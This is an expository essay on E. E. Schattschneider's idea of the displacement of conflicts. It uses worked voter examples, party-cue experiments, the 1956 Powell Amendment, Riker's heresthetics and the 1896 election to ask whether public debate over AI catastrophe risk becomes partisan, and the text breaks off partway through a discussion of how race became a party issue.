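# Displacement of conflicts when a narrow policy issue reaches a mass audience

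## What is the displacement of conflicts?

The displacement of conflicts occurs when one dominant political dispute gives way to another that divides people differently. The idea comes from the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider, who sketched it in *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope* (1957), his presidential address to the American Political Science Association. He developed it in *The Displacement of Conflicts*, the fourth chapter of *The Semisovereign People* (1960), his book on American democracy.

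His argument bears on the current debate about artificial intelligence. The worry that advanced AI could cause mass death or a permanent loss of human control (AI catastrophe concern) began with a small circle of researchers and writers. A much larger American public now argues about AI, often about party loyalty, rivalry with China, jobs, data centres or the safety of children. It is unclear whether these newcomers are taking up the researchers' worry or replacing it with other fights.

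Schattschneider made two claims. The first is that the outcome of a fight depends on who joins in, so the losing side tries to bring in the audience. The second is that a society can carry on only a few large fights, and a stronger conflict displaces weaker ones. Schattschneider came close to combining these claims into a single law that a dispute changes its subject whenever it grows, but did not write that law down.

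### The audience and the outcome

The scope of a conflict is how many people, and which people, take part in it. Schattschneider started from a fight that draws a crowd. According to the graduate students' reading notes in Wikisum's *Schattschneider*, he divided every fight into the few people at its centre and the audience around them. The audience greatly outnumbers the fighters, is never really neutral, and is very unlikely to reinforce both sides equally. A forecast based on the strength of the people who started the fight will therefore probably be wrong. The political theorist Lisa Disch quotes the principle he drew from this, "the scope of conflict determines its outcome", in *Realism for Democrats* (2018), which defends his approach against more pessimistic accounts of voters.

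While a dispute stays private, the contestants have a fair idea of who is stronger, so the stronger side has an incentive to keep it private and the weaker side has an incentive to call for help. In the 1957 address, Schattschneider explained pressure politics, the lobbying of government by organised interests, as the result of losers in private conflicts finding their situation intolerable and appealing to public authority for relief. He thought that appeals to privacy, localism, free enterprise and economy in government help to keep a dispute small, while appeals to equality, justice and freedom of speech help to enlarge it.

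The level of government also matters. In one of his examples, reported on Wikisum, a village of 1,000 people belongs to a state of 3.5 million. Moving a controversy from the village to the state makes its scope 3,500 times larger, and a majority in the village may then count for very little.

Schattschneider favoured widening the audience for a conflict. He objected to the group theories of politics popular among his colleagues, in which policy reflects a balance among organised interests, because business and the better-off did most of the organising. He thought parties competing for a national majority gave everybody else a better chance. He therefore regarded a growing audience chiefly as a remedy, and spent much less time on the possibility that the audience might take over the argument.

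### One electorate, two lines

A cleavage is a line that divides a population into opposing political sides. In chapter 4, Schattschneider drew a circle to represent the whole political community and ran two lines through it, AB and CD. Both lines divide the same people, but two neighbours on the same side of AB may be on opposite sides of CD. Changing the line changes what the fight is about, who is allied with whom and how large each side is, so it can also change who wins.

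Suppose that 100 voters disagree about two things. One is the general quarrel between a Left party and a Right party. The other is whether the government should hold back a new technology, as Slow voters want, or leave it alone, as Fast voters want.

| | Slow | Fast | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| Right | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

If people fight along the Left–Right line, the electorate splits 50 to 50 and one voter switching sides decides the result. If they fight along the Slow–Fast line, it splits 65 to 35 and the Slow side wins easily. Voters hold the same opinions in both cases, so a poll about the technology would find 65 Slow voters either way.

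When the dividing line moves from Left–Right to Slow–Fast, every voter's set of allies changes. A Left-Slow voter goes from 49 allies to 64. Of those 64, 34 were already allies and 30 are Right-Slow voters who used to be opponents. Another 15 former allies are now opponents. The move is worse for a Left-Fast voter, who goes from 49 allies to 34, 20 of whom used to be opponents.

The Slow voters can therefore act as a majority only if the 35 Left-Slow voters and the 30 Right-Slow voters rank this question above the party quarrel and are willing to stand together against members of their own parties. Slow voters are a majority within each party (35 of 50 on the Left, 30 of 50 on the Right), but a leader who campaigned on the question would risk losing that party's Fast minority. Political scientists call this a cross-cutting issue because it divides people within each party more than it divides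 the parties.

Schattschneider stressed how much effort it takes to hold a side together. A conflict unites people as well as dividing them, since nobody can fight a large battle without first consolidating a camp. The Left party in the example has to persuade its 35 Slow and 15 Fast members to overlook their difference, and anyone who revives that difference is breaking up the camp. He concluded from this that a new conflict can become dominant only when the old one gives way, which he said might happen when people subordinate it, obscure it, forget it, stop being excited by it, or come to think it irrelevant. A dispute that people rank second may come back next year, while one they have forgotten probably needs to start again from nothing.

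The diagram is the weak point of the reasoning. Schattschneider stipulated that AB and CD are completely inconsistent, then claimed that real cleavages are extremely likely to be incompatible. The diagram illustrates that claim but gives no evidence for it. A party can sometimes take a position on a new question and keep its position on the old one. Later scholars call it conflict extension when new divisions are added to older ones that do not fade.

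### The flank attack

The sociologist E. A. Ross had earlier argued that a society divided along many crossing lines may be in less danger than one split along a single line, because its conflicts interfere with one another. People who are enemies on one question are allies on another, so they are less inclined to destroy each other. Ross made an exception for cases where the lines coincide, because the conflicts then reinforce one another.

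Schattschneider replied that Ross had assumed, without saying so, that all conflicts are equal. If they were, a large number of them would produce a general low tension. But people care far more about some things than others, so it seemed to him that more intense conflicts will displace less intense ones. On this view, a large society has an enormous number of possible conflicts, and people's priorities determine which few become dominant and which stay undeveloped. Even when a person sincerely wants two things, the one they want more becomes "the enemy" of the other.

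This is why he thought an unrelated conflict more dangerous to a cause than its declared opponents. He called such a conflict a flank attack from bigger, irrelevant competitors for the public's attention and loyalty. In the electorate of 100, the Fast side can beat the Slow side directly by converting 16 of its 65 supporters, but to do that it has to keep talking about the technology. It can also beat the Slow side without converting anyone, if people come to care more about the Left–Right conflict than about the technology. The 65 then split up and join their parties without changing their opinions on the technology, and whoever is still paying attention to the issue decides it.

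Schattschneider compared the effect to a battle in which some of the troops turn at right angles, join their recent enemies and attack their former comrades. A commander who is slow to notice is left holding a deserted battlefield. The visible fight may also conceal another, between the people who gain from the present line and the people who would gain from a different one. In the example, the 35 Fast voters have good reason to keep the Left–Right line, where the contest is even, and the Slow voters have good reason to abandon it. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power" because whoever decides what a fight is about does much to decide who wins.

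He generally wrote of displacement as something politicians do on purpose, and most of his examples are of this kind. Southern conservatives used racial antagonism to keep poor whites in line. Politicians revived the hostility between North and South to break the farmers' movement of the 1890s, which was decisively defeated in the election of 1896. Others used the conflict between town and country to check the labour movement, and war to subordinate revolutions. He gave each case a sentence or so and no evidence, so they serve better as illustrations than as tests. His reasoning about intensity also doesn't require displacement to be deliberate. A more intense conflict that arises for other reasons can displace a smaller one without anyone intending it.

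In 1957 Schattschneider also suggested that nationalism was the greatest divisive force in the modern world and that it shaped the development of every other conflict. It unites people as much as it divides them, because a quarrel with another country gives people a reason to put aside their own quarrels.

### What makes a conflict dominant

Most attempts to start a political fight fail. Schattschneider observed that something becomes an issue only when an opponent takes up the challenge, not merely because someone calls it an issue. He also gave four conditions that help a conflict dominate.

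The first factor is intensity, or how strongly people feel. American political organisation had long rested on the assumption that the public was mostly indifferent, and Schattschneider argued in 1957 that even a slight rise in intensity could therefore have large consequences.

Visibility also matters, because people can feel strongly only about what they notice. In his examples, governments can raise a great deal of money through taxes that few people see, and opponents of public spending respond by making the taxes visible. Opponents of public housing likewise pressed for local referendums on each project. They were trying to get more people to look at the policy, which itself stayed the same.

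The next condition is attachment to parallel cleavages. Some issues divide people in roughly the same way as existing ones, and a successful alignment attracts many hangers-on. This is an application of Ross's exception. People on each side of a dominant dispute have a reason to suppress a smaller one that cuts across it, as the technology question does in the electorate of 100, and to adopt one that runs parallel. Had the 50 Left voters all been Slow and the 50 Right voters all Fast, both parties could have used the technology question against each other. Its original champions would have gained 50 allies but lost any chance of winning over the other 50 voters.

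The last condition is dissatisfaction with the existing alignment. Every dominant cleavage leaves many people with claims that nobody is pressing, and these people have an interest in a new line of conflict. The current majority has an interest in keeping the old line because it holds the majority together. A defeated group has to choose between continuing to fight along the old line and looking for a new combination. Schattschneider warned that diehards who keep up an old fight may become a permanent and isolated minority.

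The list is useful but loose, because he did not say how to weigh one condition against another or how an observer could measure intensity before the outcome is known. Without such a measure, there is some risk of circular reasoning, with intensity used to explain why a conflict dominates and its dominance used as proof of intensity. He acknowledged to his colleagues in 1957 that he was offering a point of view, and that a point of view "is not something that can be proved."

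A conflict can be missing from politics without a rival conflict having displaced it. Schattschneider pointed out that the surest way to prevent a fight is to provide no arena for it, or no public body with the power to act. Both parties may also avoid a question because neither could survive the struggle over it.

### Does a larger audience cause the displacement?

The claim about scope is logically separate from the claim about competing conflicts. Suppose that ten of the 100 voters begin the argument over the technology, six of them Fast and four Slow. The four are losing, so they appeal to the other 90. If the 90 respond to the question as the four put it, 61 side with Slow and 29 with Fast, and Slow wins by 65 to 35. The larger audience has changed the outcome, but the argument is still about the technology. Displacement occurs only if the 90 instead treat the argument as part of the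 conflict between Left and Right, so that it is no longer about the technology.

Schattschneider came closest to saying that the growth of a conflict produces displacement in a 1957 passage about Tom, Dick and Harry. He said that Harry changes "the nature of the conflict" between Tom and Dick by intervening, whatever he does, and that every further arrival changes it again. Schattschneider's reason was that the balance between the sides never stays the same when the number of contestants changes, and he did not say that Harry brings a different quarrel with him.

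A little further on he did connect the line of a conflict with its size, but mostly he described the line as affecting the size rather than the reverse. A sectional division, between regions, tends to keep politics small and to suppress disputes inside each region. A national division that runs through every region enlarges it. He described the nationalisation of American politics as a simultaneous change of line and growth in scope, without saying which caused the other. His example was the migration of Black Americans out of the South, which had turned race relations from a regional question into a national one.

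In the book's opening chapter, he also wrote that expansion may have consequences "extremely distasteful to the original participants", a phrase that Wikisum quotes along with his example. The Democratic Party grew enormously after 1932, and its old local organisations soon found themselves in conflict with the newcomers. This is a single case of an influx of people bringing a new conflict, and he did not claim that the conflict inside the party replaced the older one with the Republicans.

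In chapter 4, which is entirely about displacement, he traced it to unequal intensity and to strategy, and did not give the size of the audience as a cause. Still, a sensible inference from his materials is that a bigger audience would make displacement more likely. Specialists who share a technical quarrel may have few other quarrels with each other, whereas members of a mass audience also have loyalties to party, region, religion and country, some of which will be stronger than anything the specialists feel. A fair summary of his own, more modest position is that growth always alters the balance of a fight and may open the way for a different one.

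Later readers differ on how closely widening a conflict is tied to changing its subject. Disch writes that people can enlarge the scope of a conflict by adding participants "or by altering its frame" (Disch's own phrase), which makes changing the subject one way to widen a dispute. Disch also takes from Schattschneider the stronger thesis that conflicts create groups. In this reading, a population has no settled sides until leaders choose a conflict and recruit people to it. If that is right, the electorate of 100 is misleading, because it gives every voter two fixed opinions before any conflict begins. Drawing in the audience and deciding what the fight is about would be nearly the same act. The Wikisum notes, written by students, stay closer to the book and list two separate moves for a losing side, which can bring in the crowd or switch to an issue that divides people differently.

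The book has influenced political scientists most in the study of agenda-setting, the contest over which questions get attention. A later handbook chapter, *E. E. Schattschneider*, describes this as the book's major contribution and lists neglect of the media among its shortcomings. That neglect is serious for a dispute that starts among specialists, because a national audience can't see the dispute directly, as bystanders can see a street fight. The audience depends on reporters to learn that the dispute exists, and often on party cues, the signals from party leaders that supporters use to infer what position to take.

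## How does a larger audience change what a dispute is about?

A dispute's subject can change in several ways as its audience grows. People who join late may judge the question by what their party's leaders say about it, or attach a quarrel of their own. A side that is losing may raise a second question to split its opponents. Journalists and campaigns may present the dispute as another round of a fight that the public already follows. Of these, the influence of party leaders has by far the most experimental evidence.

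### Taking a side from a party

People new to a technical question seldom study it. *Understanding Public Opinion in Debates over Biomedical Research* reviews earlier research that describes people facing complexity and uncertainty as "cognitive misers", who gather only as much information as they think a decision needs. A party cue lets them decide quickly. A voter who can't judge whether a new technology is dangerous can still notice that their party's leaders want to restrict it, infer that people with similar values have looked into the matter, and agree with them. The voter may learn the party's reasons afterwards. Education does little to reduce this reliance on cues. Graduates recognise cues more easily and defend their party's position more skilfully, so when party leaders openly disagree, the gap between Republicans and Democrats tends to be wider among graduates than among non-graduates.

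A single party cue has a moderate effect on opinion. *Party over Pocketbook?* (Slothuus and Bisgaard, 2021) uses an experiment by Clifford, Leeper and Rainey on 48 policy issues as its benchmark. Participants who learned their party's position were about 8 percentage points more likely to agree with it than those who did not. On issues where most people already knew the parties' positions, the effect was about 3 points. The 8-point figure is probably the better guide to an issue that has only just reached the public.

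Even on an obscure technology, though, party cues may have little effect if the question is closely related to an older one. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* reports an experiment on proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. Messages from their own party raised the share of Democrats who wanted both geoengineering and emissions cuts from 62% to 65%, and Republicans' policy preferences barely changed. Most participants presumably already had a view on climate policy.

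People may follow their party because they are not thinking or because they lack information. Tappin and McKay (2026), in *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information on party cue influence*, report two large experiments that tested both explanations. Information about the policy weakened the influence of party cues, but effortful thinking by itself did not. Specialists may therefore be able to slow a proposal's shift into a partisan dispute by explaining what it would do, but probably not by urging the audience to think harder.

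### Arguments after the parties divide

*How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation* (2013), by James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus, reports two survey experiments on how seeing the parties as polarised affects the weight people give to arguments. One experiment was about drilling for oil and the other was about the DREAM Act, a bill offering legal status to some immigrants who had come to the United States as children.

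The researchers gave participants a strong or weak argument for the policy and a strong or weak argument against it, making four pairings. They also told participants either nothing about the parties, or the parties' positions along with a description of the parties as fairly close together or far apart. A control group for each issue brought the total to 26 groups. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (Pate, He and colleagues, including Druckman, 2026) reports that the smallest group had 44 people, and that participants rated both their support for the policy and the strength of the arguments from 1 to 7.

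Druckman and colleagues found that when the parties did not seem polarised, participants sided with the stronger argument, even when their party was on the other side. When the parties did seem polarised, participants moved towards their own party's position, and the quality of the arguments made little difference. They also rated the arguments for their party's side as stronger and were more confident in their opinions, although those opinions were based less on the substance of the question.

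This suggests that specialists with a good case can win over newcomers from both parties before the parties divide on the issue, but afterwards mainly please people already on their side. However, the experiments covered only two issues, and a later, broader experiment suggests otherwise.

Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested 48 persuasive messages on 24 issues. They told some participants that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, opposed the message's position. Learning the leader's position changed people's opinions, often by more than the message did. But the message was just as persuasive to people who knew the leader's position as to those who did not. In *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)*, Brailey and Kelly (2024) reran the analysis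 and found the result held up.

If a message raises support for a policy by 5 points and a party leader's opposition lowers it by 8, support falls by 3. The message still had its full effect, because support would have fallen by 8 without it. So partisan conflict can take over an issue even if party loyalty never stops anyone from listening to arguments, as long as the leader's position affects support more than the argument does.

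The two results conflict less than they appear to. Tappin and colleagues gave participants a leader's position without the talking points that partisan media would normally supply. They also did not vary how far apart the parties seemed, which the 2013 experiment was designed mainly to do. The later experiment is a better guide to the effect of an ordinary cue because it covers twelve times as many issues. The earlier one still suggests that open hostility between the parties reduces the influence of arguments.

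### Matters people know at first hand

Party leaders have less influence on voters' opinions when voters can rely on their own experience. Slothuus and Bisgaard tested this in Denmark in spring 2018, during a dispute over public employees' pay and working conditions. The employers had threatened to lock out 250,000 workers. About three quarters of the public employees in the survey were following the negotiations closely, and 58% expected the outcome to affect them financially.

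The chairman of the employers' organisation, a mayor from the centre-right Liberals, announced the lockout one day before a Social Democrat took over as chairman. The researchers could therefore truthfully attribute the employers' position to either party. Among public employees who supported the Social Democrats, learning that their own party backed the employers lowered support for the unions' demands by 9 points on a 100-point scale compared with hearing no party named, and by 13 points compared with hearing that the Liberals backed the employers. Liberal voters reacted in the same direction but less strongly.

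However, the average shift of 13 points was mostly moderation, and hardly anyone changed sides. The share of Social Democrats who gave the most extreme pro-union answers was 32% when the cue came from the Liberals and 9% when it came from their own party, but very few ended up agreeing with the employers. They still wanted a rise, just a smaller one.

Finnish evidence is less reassuring. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa (2025), in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State*, surveyed the same people before and after a centre-left government ended a benefit for older workers who lose their jobs. Support for the cut rose by 17 to 22 points among voters of most governing parties, but by 6 points among Left Alliance voters. Neither ideology nor economic self-interest noticeably affected the shift.

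Some of that rise may have come from people accepting a decision already made, because the second questionnaire told them that the reform had passed. Opposition voters moved in the same direction, by 4.3% of the length of the answer scale, compared with 13.3% for government voters. The difference is a more cautious estimate of the parties' influence. The benefit also had little to do with most people's daily lives, whereas the Danish employees were expecting a strike. A stake in a policy seems to protect people from cues mainly when they can see the stake clearly.

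Caring about an issue is a weaker defence against party cues. Barber and Pope (2023), in *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?*, asked 978 Americans how much they cared about each of 20 issues and later told them, on randomly chosen issues, that Trump had taken a liberal or a conservative position. On a scale from −1 to 1, a liberal cue moved Republicans 0.32 in a liberal direction on issues they did not care about at all and 0.22 on issues they cared about very much. The margins of error overlap, so this difference is only suggestive. A conservative cue moved Republicans 0.06 in a conservative direction on issues they did not care about and 0.18 on those they cared about most. Caring strongly about an issue therefore seems to make people follow their party less when it departs from its usual ideology and more when it keeps to it.

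A warning about mass death or a permanent loss of human control is therefore vulnerable to partisan influence. Nobody has first-hand knowledge of such an event, so people have little experience to weigh against cues from their party. They know far more about their jobs, electricity bills and children.

### Quarrels that newcomers bring with them

Some newcomers bring their own cause. When they see that a bill is moving, or that money or public attention has become available, they add a demand to the dispute. Everybody else then has to take a position on that demand as well as on the original question.

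In 1956, a dispute in the United States Congress over school funding became a dispute over segregation. President Eisenhower had proposed spending $1.6 billion on school construction, and The Harvard Crimson's *The Powell Amendment*, published early that year, recalled that the bill had at first seemed sure to pass quickly. Adam Clayton Powell Jr., a Democratic congressman from Harlem and a leading civil-rights campaigner, proposed denying the money to any state that defied the Supreme Court's rulings against segregation. Voteview's *84th Congress > House > Vote 122* records that on 5 July the House of Representatives adopted his amendment by 225 votes to 192. The House then defeated the amended bill. Time blamed a deep split between Northern and Southern Democrats over race, along with conservative Republicans' opposition to any federal aid for schools.

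The episode fits Schattschneider's account of displacement well, because the quarrel over race was older and more intense than the one over classrooms, and it divided people differently. But his phrase about "irrelevant" competitors does not suit Powell, who was raising an issue that the bill's supporters preferred to leave alone: the bill would have paid for segregated schools. He went on attaching the condition to education bills until 1965, and once held up an expansion of the National Guard in the same way, according to *"Powell Amendment" Blocks Federal Education Bill Over Segregation Issue*, from Today in Civil Liberties History. The original participants in a dispute may see a newcomer's demand as a distraction when it is part of the subject they had left out.

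### Splitting the winning side on purpose

William Riker, an American political scientist who introduced game theory to the study of politics, interpreted the same votes differently. He thought that opponents of school aid had used Powell's amendment to kill a bill they could not otherwise defeat. Riker called this kind of manoeuvre heresthetics. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, his 1983 presidential address to the American Political Science Association, he defined it as the "dynamic manipulation of the conditions of choice". Tulis, reviewing Riker's later work, quotes his contrast between heresthetics and rhetoric, which wins by persuasion. A heresthetician changes people's options without changing their preferences. *Losers in Politics (and How They Sometimes Become Winners)* (Shepsle 2003) presents heresthetics as the way a losing side becomes a winning one.

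A legislature of 100 members, with invented numbers, shows how the manoeuvre works.

| Group | Members | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern supporters of aid | 40 | Aid with desegregation | Aid without it | No aid |
| Southern supporters of aid | 25 | Aid without desegregation | No aid | Aid with it |
| Opponents of aid | 35 | No aid | Aid without desegregation | Aid with it |

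The original bill would pass by 65 votes to 35. If everybody votes sincerely on the amendment, it fails by 60 to 40 and the bill passes. But if the 35 opponents vote for the amendment, although it creates the outcome they like least, it passes by 75 to 25. The Southern members now prefer no aid to the amended bill, and they join the opponents to defeat it by 60 to 40. The opponents get their first choice without persuading anyone. The Northern members could stop them by voting against the amendment, but they would then have to explain to their voters why they had opposed desegregation.

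Riker was less sure of the history than this version suggests. Mackie, a critic of Riker's, notes that Riker offered strategic voting as only one of two explanations. The other was a cycle, in which no option can beat all the others. In the example, that would happen if the opponents of aid sincerely preferred the amended bill to the original. A majority would then favour the original bill over no aid, no aid over the amended bill, and the amended bill over the original. The result would depend on the order of the votes, and nobody need have voted insincerely.

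Mackie disputes Riker's reading and builds on a third account of the votes, by Krehbiel and Rivers. Much depends on whether the original bill ever had a majority. The final roll call can't settle this because the House was voting on the amended version, but the opposition of conservative Republicans gives some reason to doubt it. Such an amendment also did not always defeat a bill. According to Voteview's *86th Congress > House > Vote 136*, the House added a similar condition to another school construction bill in May 1960, by 218 votes to 181. It then passed the bill, which died later because the House Rules Committee would not let it go to a conference with the Senate.

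Riker found another case in 1902, when Senator Chauncey Depew attached a voting-rights clause to a proposal for the direct election of senators. Mackie (2009), in *Assuming irrational actors*, contests that one as well. The logic of heresthetics is sound, but scholars who have searched congressional votes for amendments that killed a bill that a majority supported have found only a handful of likely cases. Roll calls miss one important kind of success, however, because leaders who expect such an amendment may never bring the bill to the floor.

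### Stories with familiar opponents

Reporters and campaigns have practical reasons to prefer conflicts between familiar opponents. A journalist can describe a clash between Democrats and Republicans in a sentence, but has to explain a technical disagreement before an audience can follow it. A campaign already knows who its party's donors and volunteers are, but would have to find supporters of a cross-cutting cause one by one. When reporters and campaigns present a new question as a party fight, they give newcomers cues for choosing a side.

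*Does Media Coverage of Partisan Polarization Affect Political Attitudes?* reports that stories about a divided country lead people to think the public is more polarised than they had believed. They dislike this polarisation and moderate their own positions on issues, but they also come to dislike the other party more. The stories concerned divisions among ordinary citizens, whereas Druckman and colleagues described a division between the parties' leaders. This difference may explain why people moderated their views in the first case but followed their party's leaders in the second.

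A different messenger can also keep a question from becoming partisan. *Endorsements vs. information*, a series of experiments on public-health messages during the COVID-19 pandemic, found that endorsements by partisan figures often lowered people's intention to get vaccinated, and that an endorsement from Trump polarised responses. Expert guidance and nonpartisan information often worked and rarely polarised responses. The messenger's identity seems to matter less for interest groups than for parties. *How interest groups influence public opinion* concludes that the arguments such groups make matter more than which group makes them. Specialists therefore have some choice in how they reach a large audience, at least until party leaders take up the subject.

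### What capture does to a majority

Suppose that, in the earlier electorate of 65 Slow and 35 Fast voters, the Left party adopts Slow and the Right party adopts Fast. The 35 Left-Slow and 20 Right-Fast voters already agree with their party. The other 45, made up of 30 Right-Slow and 15 Left-Fast voters, are cross-pressured because their party has just rejected their view.

Let *f* be the share of cross-pressured voters who follow their party. The Slow side loses 30*f* voters on the Right and gains 15*f* on the Left, so its support becomes:

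65 − 30*f* + 15*f* = 65 − 15*f*

Using the same *f* for both parties is a simplification, but *American liberals and conservatives (mostly) respond the same to party cues* gives it some support.

| Share following their party (*f*) | Slow voters on the Left | Slow voters on the Right | Total for Slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35 of 50 | 30 of 50 | 65 |
| 1/3 | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 60 |
| 0.8 | 47 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 53 |
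| 1 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 |

If the 100 people were legislators voting on a Slow bill that needed 60 votes, the number the US Senate requires to end debate on most bills, the bill would fail once more than a third of the cross-pressured members followed their party. At *f* = 0.8 it would get 53 votes, a majority but seven short of the threshold. A poll that reported only total support would understate the change, because total support has dropped by only 12 points while the gap between the parties has grown from 10 points to 82.

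The experiments give a rough idea of how large *f* might be. At the start, 55 of the 100 people agree with the position their party is about to adopt. If a cue raises that number by 8 points, as in the benchmark of 48 issues, 8 of the 45 cross-pressured people have switched. That makes *f* about 0.18, and Slow keeps 62 votes. A rise of 20 points, similar to the raw shift among most Finnish government voters, makes *f* about 0.44 and leaves Slow with 58. One cue would probably not defeat the bill, but a lasting party campaign might. The Danish result is a reason for caution, since people who soften their demands without changing sides do not increase *f*.

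Much of the damage comes from the other party's response. If the Left adopts Slow and the Right stays silent, support rises to 65 + 15*f*, which could be as high as 80. Support falls below 65 only if the Right responds by adopting Fast, because the Right has twice as many cross-pressured members to bring into line. Swapping the parties' positions would not help, because complete capture always produces a 50-50 split when the two parties are the same size.

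Some leaders may find an evenly split public convenient. *Polarization by Design* (Kunievsky, 2025) models a leader who needs majority support, does not know which policy will be desirable later, and needs more resources to move public opinion further. Such a leader either leaves opinion alone or pushes it towards an even split. If 65 of 100 people were on the Slow side, a leader who later wanted a Fast policy would have to move 15 of them to reach 50. If only 50 were on the Slow side, the leader would have to move almost nobody. When two rival leaders alternate in power, each also has a reason to build a majority too large for the other to undo easily. This result is theoretical, and Kunievsky does not test it on real parties.

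Capture can also help the Slow side if the party that adopts its position wins a large majority. Suppose the Left wins 70 of the 100 seats, and 70% of Left members and 60% of Right members favour Slow, the same proportions as before. Slow then starts with 67 votes, 49 from the Left and 18 from the Right. Under complete capture it gets all 70 Left votes and none from the Right, a gain of three. With these proportions, complete capture adds votes only if the Left has at least 67 seats. If the Left has between 60 and 66 seats, the Slow side loses some support, but the bill still passes on Left votes alone.

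The Slow side may benefit from capture even when capture reduces its votes. A cross-cutting majority of 65 is of little use if both parties keep the question off the agenda for fear of dividing their own members. A party that has adopted the cause has a reason to bring the bill to a vote, and where a simple majority is enough, 53 votes will pass it. The drawback is that when the Right next takes power, it will have almost no members left who would defend the law.

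## Do new conflicts replace old ones or add to them?

Schattschneider's main example of one conflict replacing another was the American presidential election of 1896. Scholars have since disputed what happened in that election, and research on American parties since the 1970s has found new divisions adding to old ones.

### The election of 1896

In 1891 an alliance of farmers', labour and middle-class reform organisations founded the People's Party, or Populists. Postel (2020), in *The American Populist and Anti-Populist Legacy*, calls it the most successful third-party movement in the United States since before the Civil War. The Populists opposed banks, railways and other concentrations of wealth, and hoped to unite poor farmers and workers in every region. To do that, they had to overcome party loyalties left by the war, which had made most white Southerners Democrats and many Northerners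 Republicans.

The People's Party, also known as the Populists, won more than a million votes in the presidential election of 1892, according to Macmillan's *The People's Party and the Election of 1896*, a textbook chapter. Four years later the Democrats nominated William Jennings Bryan, who, like the Populists, wanted to expand the money supply by coining silver. The Populists endorsed Bryan, but he lost to the Republican William McKinley. Their party had collapsed by the end of the decade.

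In Schattschneider's account, the movement alarmed conservatives in both regions so much that they accepted a sectional division. Conservative Democrats faced almost no Republican opposition in the South, and Democrats seldom beat conservative Republicans in the North. A cotton farmer in Georgia and a factory worker in Ohio, who might have joined forces against the banks, ended up in opposite parties.

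Evidence from the South supports part of this. Between 1890 and 1910, eight Southern states, beginning with Mississippi, rewrote their constitutions to stop Black citizens from voting. Gunnar Myrdal's *An American Dilemma* (1944), a study of American race relations, reports that campaigners for these changes drew their main arguments from the farmers' revolt, which had shown that white solidarity might break. In North Carolina, for example, the farmers' movement had joined the Republicans in 1896, and more Black people had then gained public office than ever before. The campaigners were openly trying to stop an economic division from replacing the racial one.

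However, Schattschneider expected a stronger conflict to draw voters away from a weaker one, and the Democrats' victory did not quite fit that pattern. In Grimes County, Texas, where Black residents were a majority, many white Populists ignored the Democrats' taunts about "negro supremacy", and a coalition of Populists and Republicans won the county elections of 1896 and 1898. The Macmillan textbook recounts that the Democrats then organised a secret brotherhood and used force to keep Black people from voting in town elections. The racial appeal had failed to split the coalition, so the Democrats removed many of its voters. This reduced the scope of the conflict, as the new state constitutions did by law.

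### Mayhew's objections

Schattschneider and others generalized from the 1896 election to a theory of realignment. According to this theory, American politics goes through long stable periods separated by a few critical elections, usually listed as 1860, 1896 and 1932, in which a new cleavage replaces the old one. In *Electoral Realignments* (2002), the political scientist David Mayhew examined 15 of the theory's claims and rejected the theory as a failed model.

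Mayhew doubted that a single cleavage normally dominates national politics. *Activists and Conflict Extension in American Party Politics* (Layman, Carsey and colleagues, 2010) explains that he relied on John Gerring's evidence that the parties had disagreed on several sets of issues throughout their history. The supposed realignments also did not coincide with clear changes in what the parties disagreed about. If Gerring is right, the election of 1896 may have had no single dominant conflict to replace.

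The evidence from 1896 also fits the theory poorly. Wikisum's *Mayhew Electoral Realignments*, a set of student notes on the book, records Mayhew's view that major policy changes followed the realignments of the 1860s and 1930s but not that of the 1890s. Business had been doing well before 1896 and probably did not need a new party system to protect it. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan quotes a study of House districts that found no sudden drop in Democratic support in places that were densely populated or had many immigrants.

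Mayhew preferred to explain elections by chance events, short-term strategy and valence issues, such as prosperity, where voters want the same thing and judge which party can deliver it. For example, a depression began in 1893 under a Democratic president, and in the 1894 congressional elections the Democrats' share of House seats fell from 61.2% to 29.4%, according to *The Progressive Era* by the libertarian economist Murray Rothbard. The party lost ground in every region and income group, two years before Bryan's nomination. Voters punishing the governing party for the depression could have produced that result without any new cleavage.

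Punishment of this kind should fade, but the Democrats' weakness lasted. Campbell (2006), in *Party Systems and Realignments in the United States, 1868–2004*, found that their average share of the two-party presidential vote fell from 49.3% in 1868–92 to 45.4% in 1896–1928. Their average share of House seats was 6.5 percentage points lower from 1894 onward. The House decline was statistically significant, but the presidential decline was significant only when the 1912 election, in which the Republicans split, was excluded.

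Campbell's figures are good evidence of a lasting change in the mid-1890s. They can't show that a sectional conflict displaced an economic one, because Campbell counted only changes in the parties' national strength and set aside regional shifts that cancelled each other out. Schattschneider's reading therefore depends mainly on evidence from the South, which strongly supports his account of the defenders' motives but only weakly supports the claim that voters changed their priorities.

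The Populists' demands also outlasted their party. Postel describes reformers inside and outside both major parties taking up much of the programme over the following decades. Two of the Populists' causes, a federal income tax and the direct election of senators, became constitutional amendments in 1913.

### How race became a party issue

Race in the twentieth century is a much better documented case. *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution* (Carmines and Stimson, 1986) traces how desegregation, which once had supporters and opponents within each party, came to divide the parties from each other. Carmines and Stimson developed the argument in a book, *Issue Evolution* (1989).

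In 1945 the Democrats included both Southern segregationists and Northern liberals, and Republicans in Congress were on average more liberal on race than Democrats. By 1980 the Democrats were the more liberal party in every region, and even Southern Democrats in Congress were less conservative on race than the Republican party as a whole.

To find out when the change happened, Carmines and Stimson scored members of Congress on their desegregation votes in every session from 1945 to 1980 and measured the distance between the party averages. To study the public, they used the University of Michigan's election surveys, held roughly every two years from 1956, and a Harris poll from November 1963. They used these to measure whether people saw a difference between the parties on race, whether racial liberals and racial conservatives felt differently about the parties, and how far ordinary Democrats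 and Republicans disagreed about desegregation.

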